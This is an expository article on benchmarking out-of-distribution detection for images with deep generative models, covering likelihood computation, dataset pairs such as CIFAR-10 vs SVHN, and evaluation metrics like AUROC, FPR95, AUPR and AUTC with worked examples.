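# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models on pairs of image datasets

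## The task, the models and the datasets

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. In the unsupervised version for images, the training data is a set of unlabelled images from a single source, called the in-distribution (ID) data. Developers use this set to train a deep generative model, a neural network that learns the distribution of a dataset's images. A rule then turns the model's output for a new image into one number, the OOD score. A higher score should mean that the image is more likely to have come from a different source. The model and the rule together form the detector. Since about 2018, researchers have usually tested detectors using a second dataset. For example, they might train the model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then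 check whether the scores separate new CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This dataset pair is written CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, with the in-distribution dataset first. Researchers still disagree about what to conclude from a good result on such pairs.

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task as using training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from a distribution $p$ to assign a score $S(x)$ to every possible image, so that images with low scores resemble draws from $p$ in meaning. "Unsupervised" means that the detector gets no class labels in training. *DOI* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) compares this with ordinary two-class classification. A classifier that separates animals from house numbers trains on examples of both, whereas an OOD detector trains only on the animals,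 and the other class could be house numbers, faces, X-rays or anything else.

OOD detection matters in practice because a deployed classifier returns one of its labels for any input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels a house number as a horse. A detector placed in front of the classifier could hold such an input back or send it to a person. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a version of this that fits a density to the training inputs and refuses to predict wherever the density is low, since the classifier probably had few examples there to learn from. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, name medical imaging and autonomous driving as settings where an undetected OOD input could do harm. The restriction to ID data fits these settings because nobody can collect examples of every kind of OOD input in advance.

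### How a model yields a number for an image

Most of these detectors start from the likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to an image, usually given as a logarithm. Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images. Because a density must integrate to one over all possible images, raising it in one region lowers it elsewhere, and one would expect images unlike the training data to have low density. The obvious OOD score is therefore the negative log-likelihood. Model families differ in how they compute the likelihood and whether they compute it exactly.

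A flow is a chain of invertible layers that carries an image $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$ with the same number of dimensions. The designer fixes a simple distribution for $z$, normally a standard Gaussian, and *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) gives the change-of-variables formula from which the image's density follows:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x^{T}}\right|$$

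The first term is the Gaussian's log-density at $f(x)$, the point the image maps to. The second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. The Jacobian matrix $\partial f(x)/\partial x^{T}$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ expands a tiny volume around $x$. For example, if an image is a single pixel and $f(x) = 3x$, the probability in a short interval around $x$ spreads over an interval three times as wide in $z$, so the density at $x$ is three times the Gaussian's density at $3x$. An image can therefore have a high likelihood because it maps to a point near the centre of the Gaussian or because $f$ stretches space strongly around it.

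For a small colour image the Jacobian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, and computing a general determinant of that size for every image would take far too much computation. RealNVP avoids this computation with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into halves $x_a$ and $x_b$, copies $x_b$ unchanged, and replaces $x_a$ with $s \odot x_a + t$, where a neural network computes the scale $s$ and the shift $t$ from $x_b$ alone. To invert the layer, the model recomputes $s$ and $t$ from the copied half, then subtracts $t$ and divides by $s$. The log-determinant is the sum of the values $\log|s|$. *Glow* (2018), the flow that appears most often in this literature, adds learned 1×1 convolutions to mix the channels between coupling layers, where earlier flows only permuted them.

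PixelCNN reaches an exact figure by another route. van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the probability of an image of $n \times n$ pixels as a product over its pixels, row by row from the top left:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n^2} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Within each pixel, the network predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. For each value, it outputs 256 probabilities, one for each 8-bit brightness level. Masks on the convolution filters block everything below and to the right, so no prediction can use the value it has to predict. The score of a 32×32 colour image is the sum of the log probabilities of its 3,072 actual values. Scoring takes a single pass because the whole image is already available, but generating a new image has to go pixel by pixel. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*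 (2016) keeps the same factorisation in an improved network, the gated PixelCNN.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each image as the product of a hidden code $z$: draw a code from a simple prior, then draw the pixels from a distribution that a decoder network computes from the code. The likelihood is the average of $p(x \mid z)$ over all codes, and that integral is out of reach. So a second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the codes that could have produced the image, which gives a lower bound:

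$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the image from the proposed codes. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the encoder's distribution over codes and the prior. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on the encoder's error, which can vary from image to image. A low bound may mean that the image is improbable under the model, or only that the encoder, which was trained on ID images alone, approximated the distribution over codes poorly for that image.

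Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Most detectors that use one read off how badly it does so. Javid and colleagues write this score as

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left\| D(\alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon,\, t) - x \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ weight the image and the noise in the mixture at level $t$, and $D$ is the trained denoiser. The formula takes the squared difference between the test image and the network's denoised version of it, averaged over noise levels and draws. The hope is that a denoiser trained only on CIFAR-10 will do worse on anything else. A low error shows that an image is easy to denoise, but Javid and colleagues point out that such an image need not be ID. Diffusion models can also supply likelihoods. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) derives a bound on the log-likelihood,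 while Dauncey and colleagues used the likelihood of a single denoising step. One trained network, or backbone, can therefore serve several detectors that give quite different scores for the same image.

Raw log-likelihoods of images are large and grow with the number of pixels, so papers usually report bits per dimension:

$$\mathrm{bpd}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

$D$ is the number of values in the image, which is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 28 × 28 = 784 for a greyscale MNIST digit. Fewer bits per dimension means that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a discrete model's average negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average number of bits an ideal lossless code based on the model would use for an image. A model that gave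 all 256 brightness levels equal probability would use 8 bits per dimension. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a small Glow on CIFAR-10 that averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on that dataset's test images.

Flows need an extra step because they define a density over continuous values, whereas stored pixels are whole numbers. Without it, a flow could place arbitrarily high density on those numbers and so reach an arbitrarily high likelihood. Dequantisation prevents this by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues showed that the average log-density of the noisy images can never exceed the average log-probability that the same model gives to the original whole-number images, so raising the first raises a lower bound on the second. According to *Information Theoretic Learning for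 Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), the practice was still standard in 2025. A flow's bits per dimension are therefore not quite comparable with a PixelCNN's, since the flow reports a bound and the PixelCNN an exact value. This matters less for OOD detection, because a detector only has to rank images under a single model, and a constant offset does not affect the ranking.

### The datasets

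Nearly all the images come from public collections that other researchers assembled to train classifiers. The generative model is trained without the class labels, which only indicate what the pictures show.

| Dataset | Content | Original format | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 10 | 70,000 |
| FashionMNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 28×28, grey | 10 | 70,000 |
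| KMNIST | cursive Japanese characters | 28×28, grey | 10 | 70,000 |
| notMNIST | letters A to J in many typefaces | 28×28, grey | 10 | about 19,000 in the hand-cleaned part |
| Omniglot | handwritten characters from 50 alphabets | 105×105, grey | 1,623 | 32,460 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, scenes | 32×32, colour | 100 | 60,000 |
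| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 32×32, colour | 10 | 99,289 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 178×218, colour | 10,177 people | about 200,000 |
| TinyImageNet | a subset of ImageNet's photographs | 64×64, colour | 200 | 100,000 for training |
| LSUN | rooms, buildings and outdoor scenes | larger photographs, colour | 10 scene types | millions |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | small crops of varying size, colour | 43 | 51,839 |
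| ImageNet32 | ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 | 32×32, colour | 1,000 | about 1.3 million |

Most of the greyscale datasets show a light figure on a large, empty black background. The colour datasets range from fairly plain (SVHN) to busy (TinyImageNet). Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, warn that CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share certain kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so strictly speaking neither is entirely OOD for a model of CIFAR-10. Pairs like these, whose datasets are alike in content and style, are called near pairs, while pairs that plainly differ, such as CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, are called far pairs.

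The two datasets in a pair must have the same image format. A flow maps a fixed number of values to the same number of values, so a network built for 3,072 inputs cannot take a 784-value digit. A mismatch would also spoil the test, because a rule that flagged every image of the wrong shape would score perfectly without using the images' content. Serrà and colleagues convert every image to three channels of 32×32 pixels. They resize with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, and copy a grey channel into all three. An Omniglot character loses about nine tenths of its pixels in the resizing, and a CelebA face loses even more. This processing can itself affect how easy a pair is. CIFAR-10 and SVHN already share a format, as do MNIST and FashionMNIST, which may be part of the reason researchers use these pairs so often.

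### Building a pair

In their CIFAR-10 vs SVHN experiment, for example, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model, reduced to fit on a single GPU, only on CIFAR-10's training images, for 100,000 steps of 32 images each. With the weights fixed, they computed the log-likelihood of every image in the CIFAR-10 test set (10,000 images) and the SVHN test set (26,032 images). They then plotted a histogram of the log-likelihoods for each set, normalised because the sets differ in size, and overlaid the two.

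If the method works, the CIFAR-10 histogram sits at high likelihood, the SVHN histogram sits at lower likelihood, and a threshold between them makes a usable detector. Where the two overlap, any threshold will misclassify some images. The histograms can also be in the wrong order, as Nalisnick and colleagues found when SVHN received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

The comparison uses held-out CIFAR-10 images because a model fits its own training images slightly better than new ones from the same source (3.386 against 3.464 bits per dimension for this Glow), and a detector that only separated training images from other images would seem to work against any other data, including more CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues instead compare the OOD images with the training images. As a check, they also scored CIFAR-10's own test images, which came out as slightly more out-of-distribution than the training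 set under their Glow. Test sets also vary in size. Javid and colleagues, for example, draw 500 ID and 500 OOD images for each pair, plus a separate 500 ID images to calibrate the detector.

SVHN vs CIFAR-10 is a different test from CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. It needs a new model trained on house numbers, and the photographs of animals and vehicles become the OOD data. The result can also differ. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow on SVHN, it gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, as a detector requires, and they saw the same asymmetry between FashionMNIST and MNIST. A result for A vs B is therefore no evidence about B vs A, and a collection of $n$ datasets offers up to $n(n-1)$ pairs. Javid and colleagues test each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA) as the ID data against the other three, which gives twelve pairs.

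All of these are what Chen and colleagues call natural OOD data, meaning real images collected for an unrelated purpose. Researchers also test detectors on artificial inputs, which pose different problems. Serrà and colleagues made one set of pure noise, with every value drawn at random, and another in which each image is a single flat colour. Both are extreme cases that a camera will seldom produce. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 15.773 bits per dimension to random images and 0.589 to a uniform grey image, compared with 3.464 for real CIFAR-10 images.

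Corrupted inputs are ID images that have been blurred, faded or otherwise degraded. The tester can control how severe the damage is, which no pair of datasets allows, but it is less clear whether the degraded images should count as OOD. Dauncey and colleagues' definition is based on meaning, so a faded image of a horse should probably get a low OOD score because it still shows a horse. An engineer with a failing camera, however, might well want it flagged.

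To make an adversarial input, an opponent alters an image until the model gets it wrong, keeping the changes too small for people to notice. The attacks on generative models that Nalisnick and colleagues cite require access to the model. Researchers collected SVHN's images of house numbers to train models to read digits, years before Glow existed, so when a detector fails on SVHN, no opponent caused the failure.

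## How one pair is scored

A detector gives an OOD score to each test image in both datasets of a pair. The user chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every image that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD images flagged at that threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID images flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more ID images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that every paper they came across in the field reported the area under this curve, the AUROC.

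### Counting comparisons

Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD images score 3, 4, 5 and 7. In the table, the threshold starts at the highest score and decreases. Precision, in the last column, is the share of flagged images that are OOD.

| Threshold | OOD images flagged | ID images flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
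| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

One could plot the TPR and FPR columns and measure the area, but there is an easier way. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the area equals a probability:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{out}} > s_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{out}} = s_{\text{in}})$$

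Here $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a randomly drawn OOD image and $s_{\text{in}}$ that of a randomly drawn ID image. Comparing every OOD image with every ID image, which makes 16 comparisons here, gives an estimate of the AUROC. The OOD image with a score of 3 scores higher than two ID images and ties with a third, for 2.5 points. The images with scores of 4 and 5 each score higher than three ID images, and the one with a score of 7 scores higher than all four. The total is 12.5 out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.78.

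An AUROC of 1.0 means that every OOD image scores above every ID image, so at least one threshold separates them without error. A detector that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5, but a detector can also get 0.5 with scores that are far from random. For example, the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave pure noise a far lower likelihood than real photographs, and flat grey a far higher one. An OOD set made up half of noise and half of flat grey would therefore give an AUROC near 0.5, even though the likelihoods separate both kinds of image from CIFAR-10 very well.

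An AUROC near 0 also indicates good separation, but with the two datasets in the wrong order. A pair with an AUROC below 0.5 is called an inverted pair. Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but the tester only knows to do this after seeing the OOD data, so the result should not count as a success. The reversed score would also accept pure noise as ID.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking logarithms, converting to bits per dimension or multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. This is useful for comparing a detector that outputs a likelihood with one that outputs a denoising error, since the two have no common scale.

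### Which class is positive

Many papers also report the false positive rate at a single threshold, usually where the TPR reaches 95% (FPR95) or 80% (FPR80). In the toy case, catching at least 95% of the four OOD images means catching all four, which requires a threshold of 3 and gives an FPR of 0.50.

This calculation treats OOD images as the positive class, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) does, so its FPR95 is the false alarm rate on ID images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats ID images as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. In the toy case, the detector would have to accept every image with a score up to 6, including three of the four OOD images. The same eight scores therefore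 give an FPR95 of 0.75 under this convention, compared with 0.50 under the first.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2023 and found that some papers never state which class is positive. Both versions are still in use. ID is positive in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), while *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts ID images mistaken for OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, mixes the two, calling OOD positive but setting its threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses a clearer measure, fixing the false alarm rate at 5% and reporting the share of OOD images caught. AUROC avoids the problem because swapping the classes and reversing the score doesn't change the outcome of any comparison.

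The two versions of FPR95 also set the threshold from different data. When ID is the positive class, the threshold depends only on the ID scores, so it is the same for every OOD dataset. When OOD is the positive class, the threshold depends on the OOD scores and changes with each OOD dataset, so a user could not set it without already having examples of the data the detector is supposed to catch.

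### Precision and base rates

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. AUPR (or AUPRC) is the area under this curve. A common way to calculate it is average precision, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes as

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{j}(R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall at the $j$-th distinct score, counting down from the highest. In the toy case recall rises by a quarter at the thresholds 7, 5, 4 and 3, so the result is the mean of the precisions there, 0.77. With ID images as the positive class it is 0.83. Careful papers label the two versions AUPR-Out and AUPR-In.

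TPR and FPR each concern a single class, so the mix of images in the test does not affect them. Precision does depend on the mix. If $\pi$ is the share of images that are OOD,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

A detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 0.94 when there are equal numbers of ID and OOD images. If only 1% of images are OOD, which is probably closer to the share in practice, the same detector's precision falls to 0.14. Of 10,000 images, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 80 of them, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so only 80 of the 575 flagged images are OOD.

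AUPR inherits this dependence. A random ranking has an expected AUPR of about $\pi$. The worst possible ranking does not score 0 either, since precision cannot fall below a certain level once the detector has flagged every negative. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that the minimum depends only on $\pi$:

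$$\mathrm{AUPR}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

This matters for dataset pairs because the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets combined are 72% SVHN. The table shows the effect for several mixtures, with OOD as the positive class throughout.

| Test mixture | OOD share | Precision at TPR 0.80, FPR 0.05 | AUPR of a random ranking | Lowest possible AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOD image in 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
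| 1 OOD image to 5 ID images | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10, all test images | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Equal numbers | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, all test images | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

An AUPR of 0.55 would be well above chance for SVHN vs CIFAR-10 but close to the worst possible result for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. AUPRs are therefore comparable between pairs only when the ratio of OOD to ID images is the same, and papers use different ratios. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, for instance, uses one OOD image for every five ID images.

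Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report both versions of AUPR. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, one of their detectors has an AUROC of 0.955, an AUPR-In of 0.919 and an AUPR-Out of 0.969. As expected, the higher AUPR is for the larger class. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the reported AUPR-Out is again higher (0.992 against 0.923), even though the ID images are now in the majority. This could be due to where the errors fall in the ranking or to a swapped label.

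Papers also disagree about whether AUPR is the better measure when OOD images are rare. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), from which the field took both metrics, includes AUPR because AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. *What Information Matters?* makes the same argument a decade later. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject it in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They consider a model that corrects a single mistake, meaning two neighbouring images ranked in the wrong order. Each correction raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPR more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. In their view, the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, which class imbalance does not determine.

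McDermott and colleagues seem right about comparing detectors. Someone who reviews every flagged image still needs to know the precision, which an AUPR measured on a benchmark's own mixture does not give. That reviewer would do better to use the formula above with a published TPR and FPR and the share of OOD images they expect.

### Reading a published row

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a PixelCNN++, a later variant of PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10. They then drew equal numbers of test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On this pair, the plain likelihood, one of their baselines, had an AUROC of 0.095, an AUPRC of 0.320 and an FPR80 of 1.000.

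The AUROC means that a random SVHN image gets a higher OOD score than a random CIFAR-10 image less than one time in ten, so this pair is severely inverted. The model's average bits per dimension are consistent with this, at 3.20 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on SVHN.

The AUPRC of 0.320 looks milder but is very nearly the minimum. With classes of equal size, a random ranking scores 0.5 and the worst possible one scores 0.307. Boyd and colleagues suggest rescaling AUPR so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1, which would turn 0.320 into 0.02. AUPRC also barely distinguishes between bad results near this minimum. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST, the plain likelihood had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.089 and the same AUPRC.

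Mahmood and colleagues, who reprint other figures from this table, list the AUPRC as AUPR-In, which makes CIFAR-10 the positive class. On that reading, an FPR80 of 1.000 means that a threshold that accepts 80% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepts practically every SVHN image. If SVHN were positive, it would mean catching 80% of the SVHN images requires flagging practically every CIFAR-10 image. Either way, the detector is useless at that threshold. An FPR80 of 1.000 is the worst possible value, but unlike the AUROC, it does not indicate that reversing the score would separate the two datasets well.

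### Sampling error and retraining

Another draw of test images from the same sources would give a slightly different AUROC. The usual estimate of this error comes from a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, give a version of it, which for an AUROC of $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_{\text{out}}-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_{\text{in}}-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{(n_{\text{in}}-1)(n_{\text{out}}-1)}$$

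with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random OOD images both outscore the same ID image, and $Q_2$ the chance that one OOD image outscores two ID images. The formula needs them because the comparisons are not independent: with 10,000 images a side there are 100 million comparisons, but a single odd image takes part in 10,000 of them. The short expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume that the scores follow exponential distributions, so the result is approximate.

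For an AUROC of 0.90 with 10,000 images on each side, the standard error is about 0.002, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.896 to 0.904. With 500 images on each side, the number Javid and colleagues use, the standard error is about 0.010. They report AUROCs to three decimals, but their detector's scores of 0.952 on CIFAR-10 vs LSUN, 0.955 on CIFAR-10 vs iSUN (another set of scene photographs) and 0.947 on CIFAR-10 vs Textures are close enough that the differences could easily come from which images were sampled. The best competing detector scored 0.831 on Textures, a gap too large to explain that way.

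When the classes are unequal, the size of the smaller one limits how precisely the AUROC can be estimated. *Resolving power* (2023) applies the Hanley–McNeil formula to a case where 1% of the examples are positive and the AUROC is 0.65, and finds a 95% interval of 0.591 to 0.709. When two detectors score the same images, their errors tend to be correlated, so checking whether their intervals overlap is not enough to compare them. Cho and colleagues describe a method by DeLong that accounts for this correlation.

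None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs. Ren and colleagues trained each of their models ten times, with different starting weights and a different order of training images. For the plain likelihood on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, they report a standard error of 0.003 for the AUROC, about the size of the sampling error. For their own detector, which uses the ratio of two models' likelihoods, they report a mean AUROC of 0.931, with 0.032 in brackets.

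These figures are probably standard deviations rather than standard errors. One entry in the same table has a mean FPR80 of 0.066 with 0.123 in brackets, and ten numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard error above 0.07. Even as a standard deviation, 0.032 is more than ten times the sampling error. If such a detector is trained once and scores 0.93, another training run could easily have given 0.90 or 0.96, however many test images were used.

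### Does a high AUROC come with a usable threshold?

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC covers all thresholds, whereas a working detector needs a single one. An AUROC of 1.0 guarantees only that some threshold separates the two test sets perfectly. One detector might leave a wide gap between the two sets' scores and another hardly any. With the narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold could let through many OOD images or flag many ID ones. They also criticise treating each pair as a separate problem with its own best threshold. Someone who deploys a CIFAR-10 detector has to set one threshold before knowing whether the OOD images will show house numbers or bedrooms.

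They propose adding the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the area under the curve of FPR against the threshold (AUFPR) and the corresponding area for the false negative rate, the share of OOD images missed (AUFNR). Lower is better. A detector that gives every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a random detector has an AUTC of 0.5.

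AUTC turns out to be simpler than it looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the FPR curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the false negative curve equals one minus the mean OOD score. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{s}_{\text{in}} - \bar{s}_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{out}}$ are the two mean scores. Only the distance between the means counts, and the overlap between the two sets does not. Suppose that one detector gives every ID image 0.4 and every OOD image 0.6. Its AUTC is 0.4 and its AUROC is 1.0. Suppose that another gives 40% of ID images and 60% of OOD images a score of 1, and everything else 0. Its AUTC is also 0.4, but its AUROC is only 0.60.

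Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge some limits of AUTC. It rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which is undesirable if the score should express the probability that an image is OOD. It gives missed OOD images and false alarms equal weight. Transforming the scores also changes the AUTC, which is a particular problem for generative models because a log-likelihood has no natural range from 0 to 1. If a tester rescaled by the lowest and highest score, one image of pure noise could squeeze all the other scores together at one end and push the AUTC towards 0.5, while hardly changing the AUROC.

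They tried the metric on two detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers, ODIN and SNGP. Neither is a generative model, but the metrics work the same way. The table gives their results for three OOD datasets, with the share of OOD images each detector missed when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

| OOD dataset | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: AUTC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: AUTC | SNGP: missed |
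|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 0.979 | 0.352 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 0.161 | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 0.404 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 0.183 | 5.0% |

On LSUN and SVHN, SNGP is better by every measure. On TinyImageNet, ODIN has the higher AUROC but SNGP has the better AUTC. ODIN missed far fewer images there at the common threshold, so AUROC was the better guide in the one case where the two metrics favored different detectors. The evidence that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues offer from real detectors is limited to these three datasets and two detectors, and it does not settle whether better separation makes detection more robust.

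There are further arguments for AUROC. The size of a gap between scores means little when the scale is arbitrary, and a user can set a threshold without knowing the scale by taking the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out ID images. About 5% of further ID images will then raise false alarms, however spread out the scores are. McDermott and colleagues add that when nobody has specified an application, there is no reason to value one ranking mistake over another, and AUROC treats them all alike. A benchmark pair such as CIFAR-10 vs SVHN has no specified application. AUTC has not displaced AUROC, although *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, discusses both.

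The point about a single threshold still holds despite this defence. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, reports that a detector can separate normal from anomalous scores well and still be slow to cross the threshold set for deployment. With its threshold set on CIFAR-10 alone, ODIN missed half of the SVHN images, even though its AUROC was 0.899 and both error rates were 18.5% with a threshold chosen specially for SVHN. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the error rates at one fixed threshold next to any summary metric, using the same threshold for every OOD dataset and choosing it without the OOD images in the final test.

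## The case for a few telling pairs

Many of the best-known papers on OOD detection with generative models use one to ten dataset pairs. The researchers have seldom defended this choice in general terms, so readers have to infer most of the case for it from the design of the experiments.

One argument for using a few telling pairs is that a single clear counterexample refutes a general claim, however many other pairs behave as expected. Until 2018, many researchers expected a generative model that fits its training images well to give lower likelihood to images of something else. If a model of CIFAR-10 gave high likelihood to CIFAR-100, the counterexample would not be clear, because one could reply that the two datasets show some of the same kinds of things. That objection does not apply to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

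Working with few pairs also leaves time to find out why a model fails. Each new ID dataset needs a newly trained model, so a researcher with dozens of pairs will probably train each model once and record a score. With one pair, the researcher can switch model families, decompose the likelihood or alter the images, and see whether the failure persists. Ren and colleagues come closest to making this argument explicitly. They write that their image experiments are meant to show that their score corrects for one particular source of error, not to achieve state-of-the-art results. Two pairs are enough to show this if the error occurs in both.

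Finally, when papers share a dataset pair, readers can check whether other groups find the same failure and see roughly how much each new score changes the AUROC. Ren and colleagues chose FashionMNIST vs MNIST and CIFAR-10 vs SVHN because earlier papers had used them, and later groups did the same. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, five papers using three model families all found that the plain likelihood had an AUROC below 0.2.

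### The founding result

The CIFAR-10 vs SVHN pair became famous through an experiment in which Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small Glow on CIFAR-10. The SVHN test images averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for CIFAR-10's own test images. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model's density at a typical SVHN image was roughly $2^{3300}$ times its density at a typical CIFAR-10 image. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST, the FashionMNIST images averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and the MNIST images 1.833. Histograms showed that the whole OOD set had shifted towards higher likelihood, so the difference in averages was not due to a few extreme images.

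The same inversion appeared on CelebA vs SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RealNVP behaved like Glow. A PixelCNN and a VAE also inverted both of the main pairs, so the problem is not limited to flows.

The failure occurs in only one direction, and the models' scores on SVHN's test images help explain why. The SVHN-trained Glow averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on these images, and the CIFAR-10 model, which was trained on no house numbers, averaged only 0.33 more. House numbers seem to take few bits to encode with any reasonable model of small colour images, while photographs of animals and vehicles take many even with a model trained on them.

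Nalisnick and colleagues then used CIFAR-10 vs SVHN to rule out some simpler explanations. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. They also averaged the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models and got nearly identical results, so the effect did not come from a single unusual training run.

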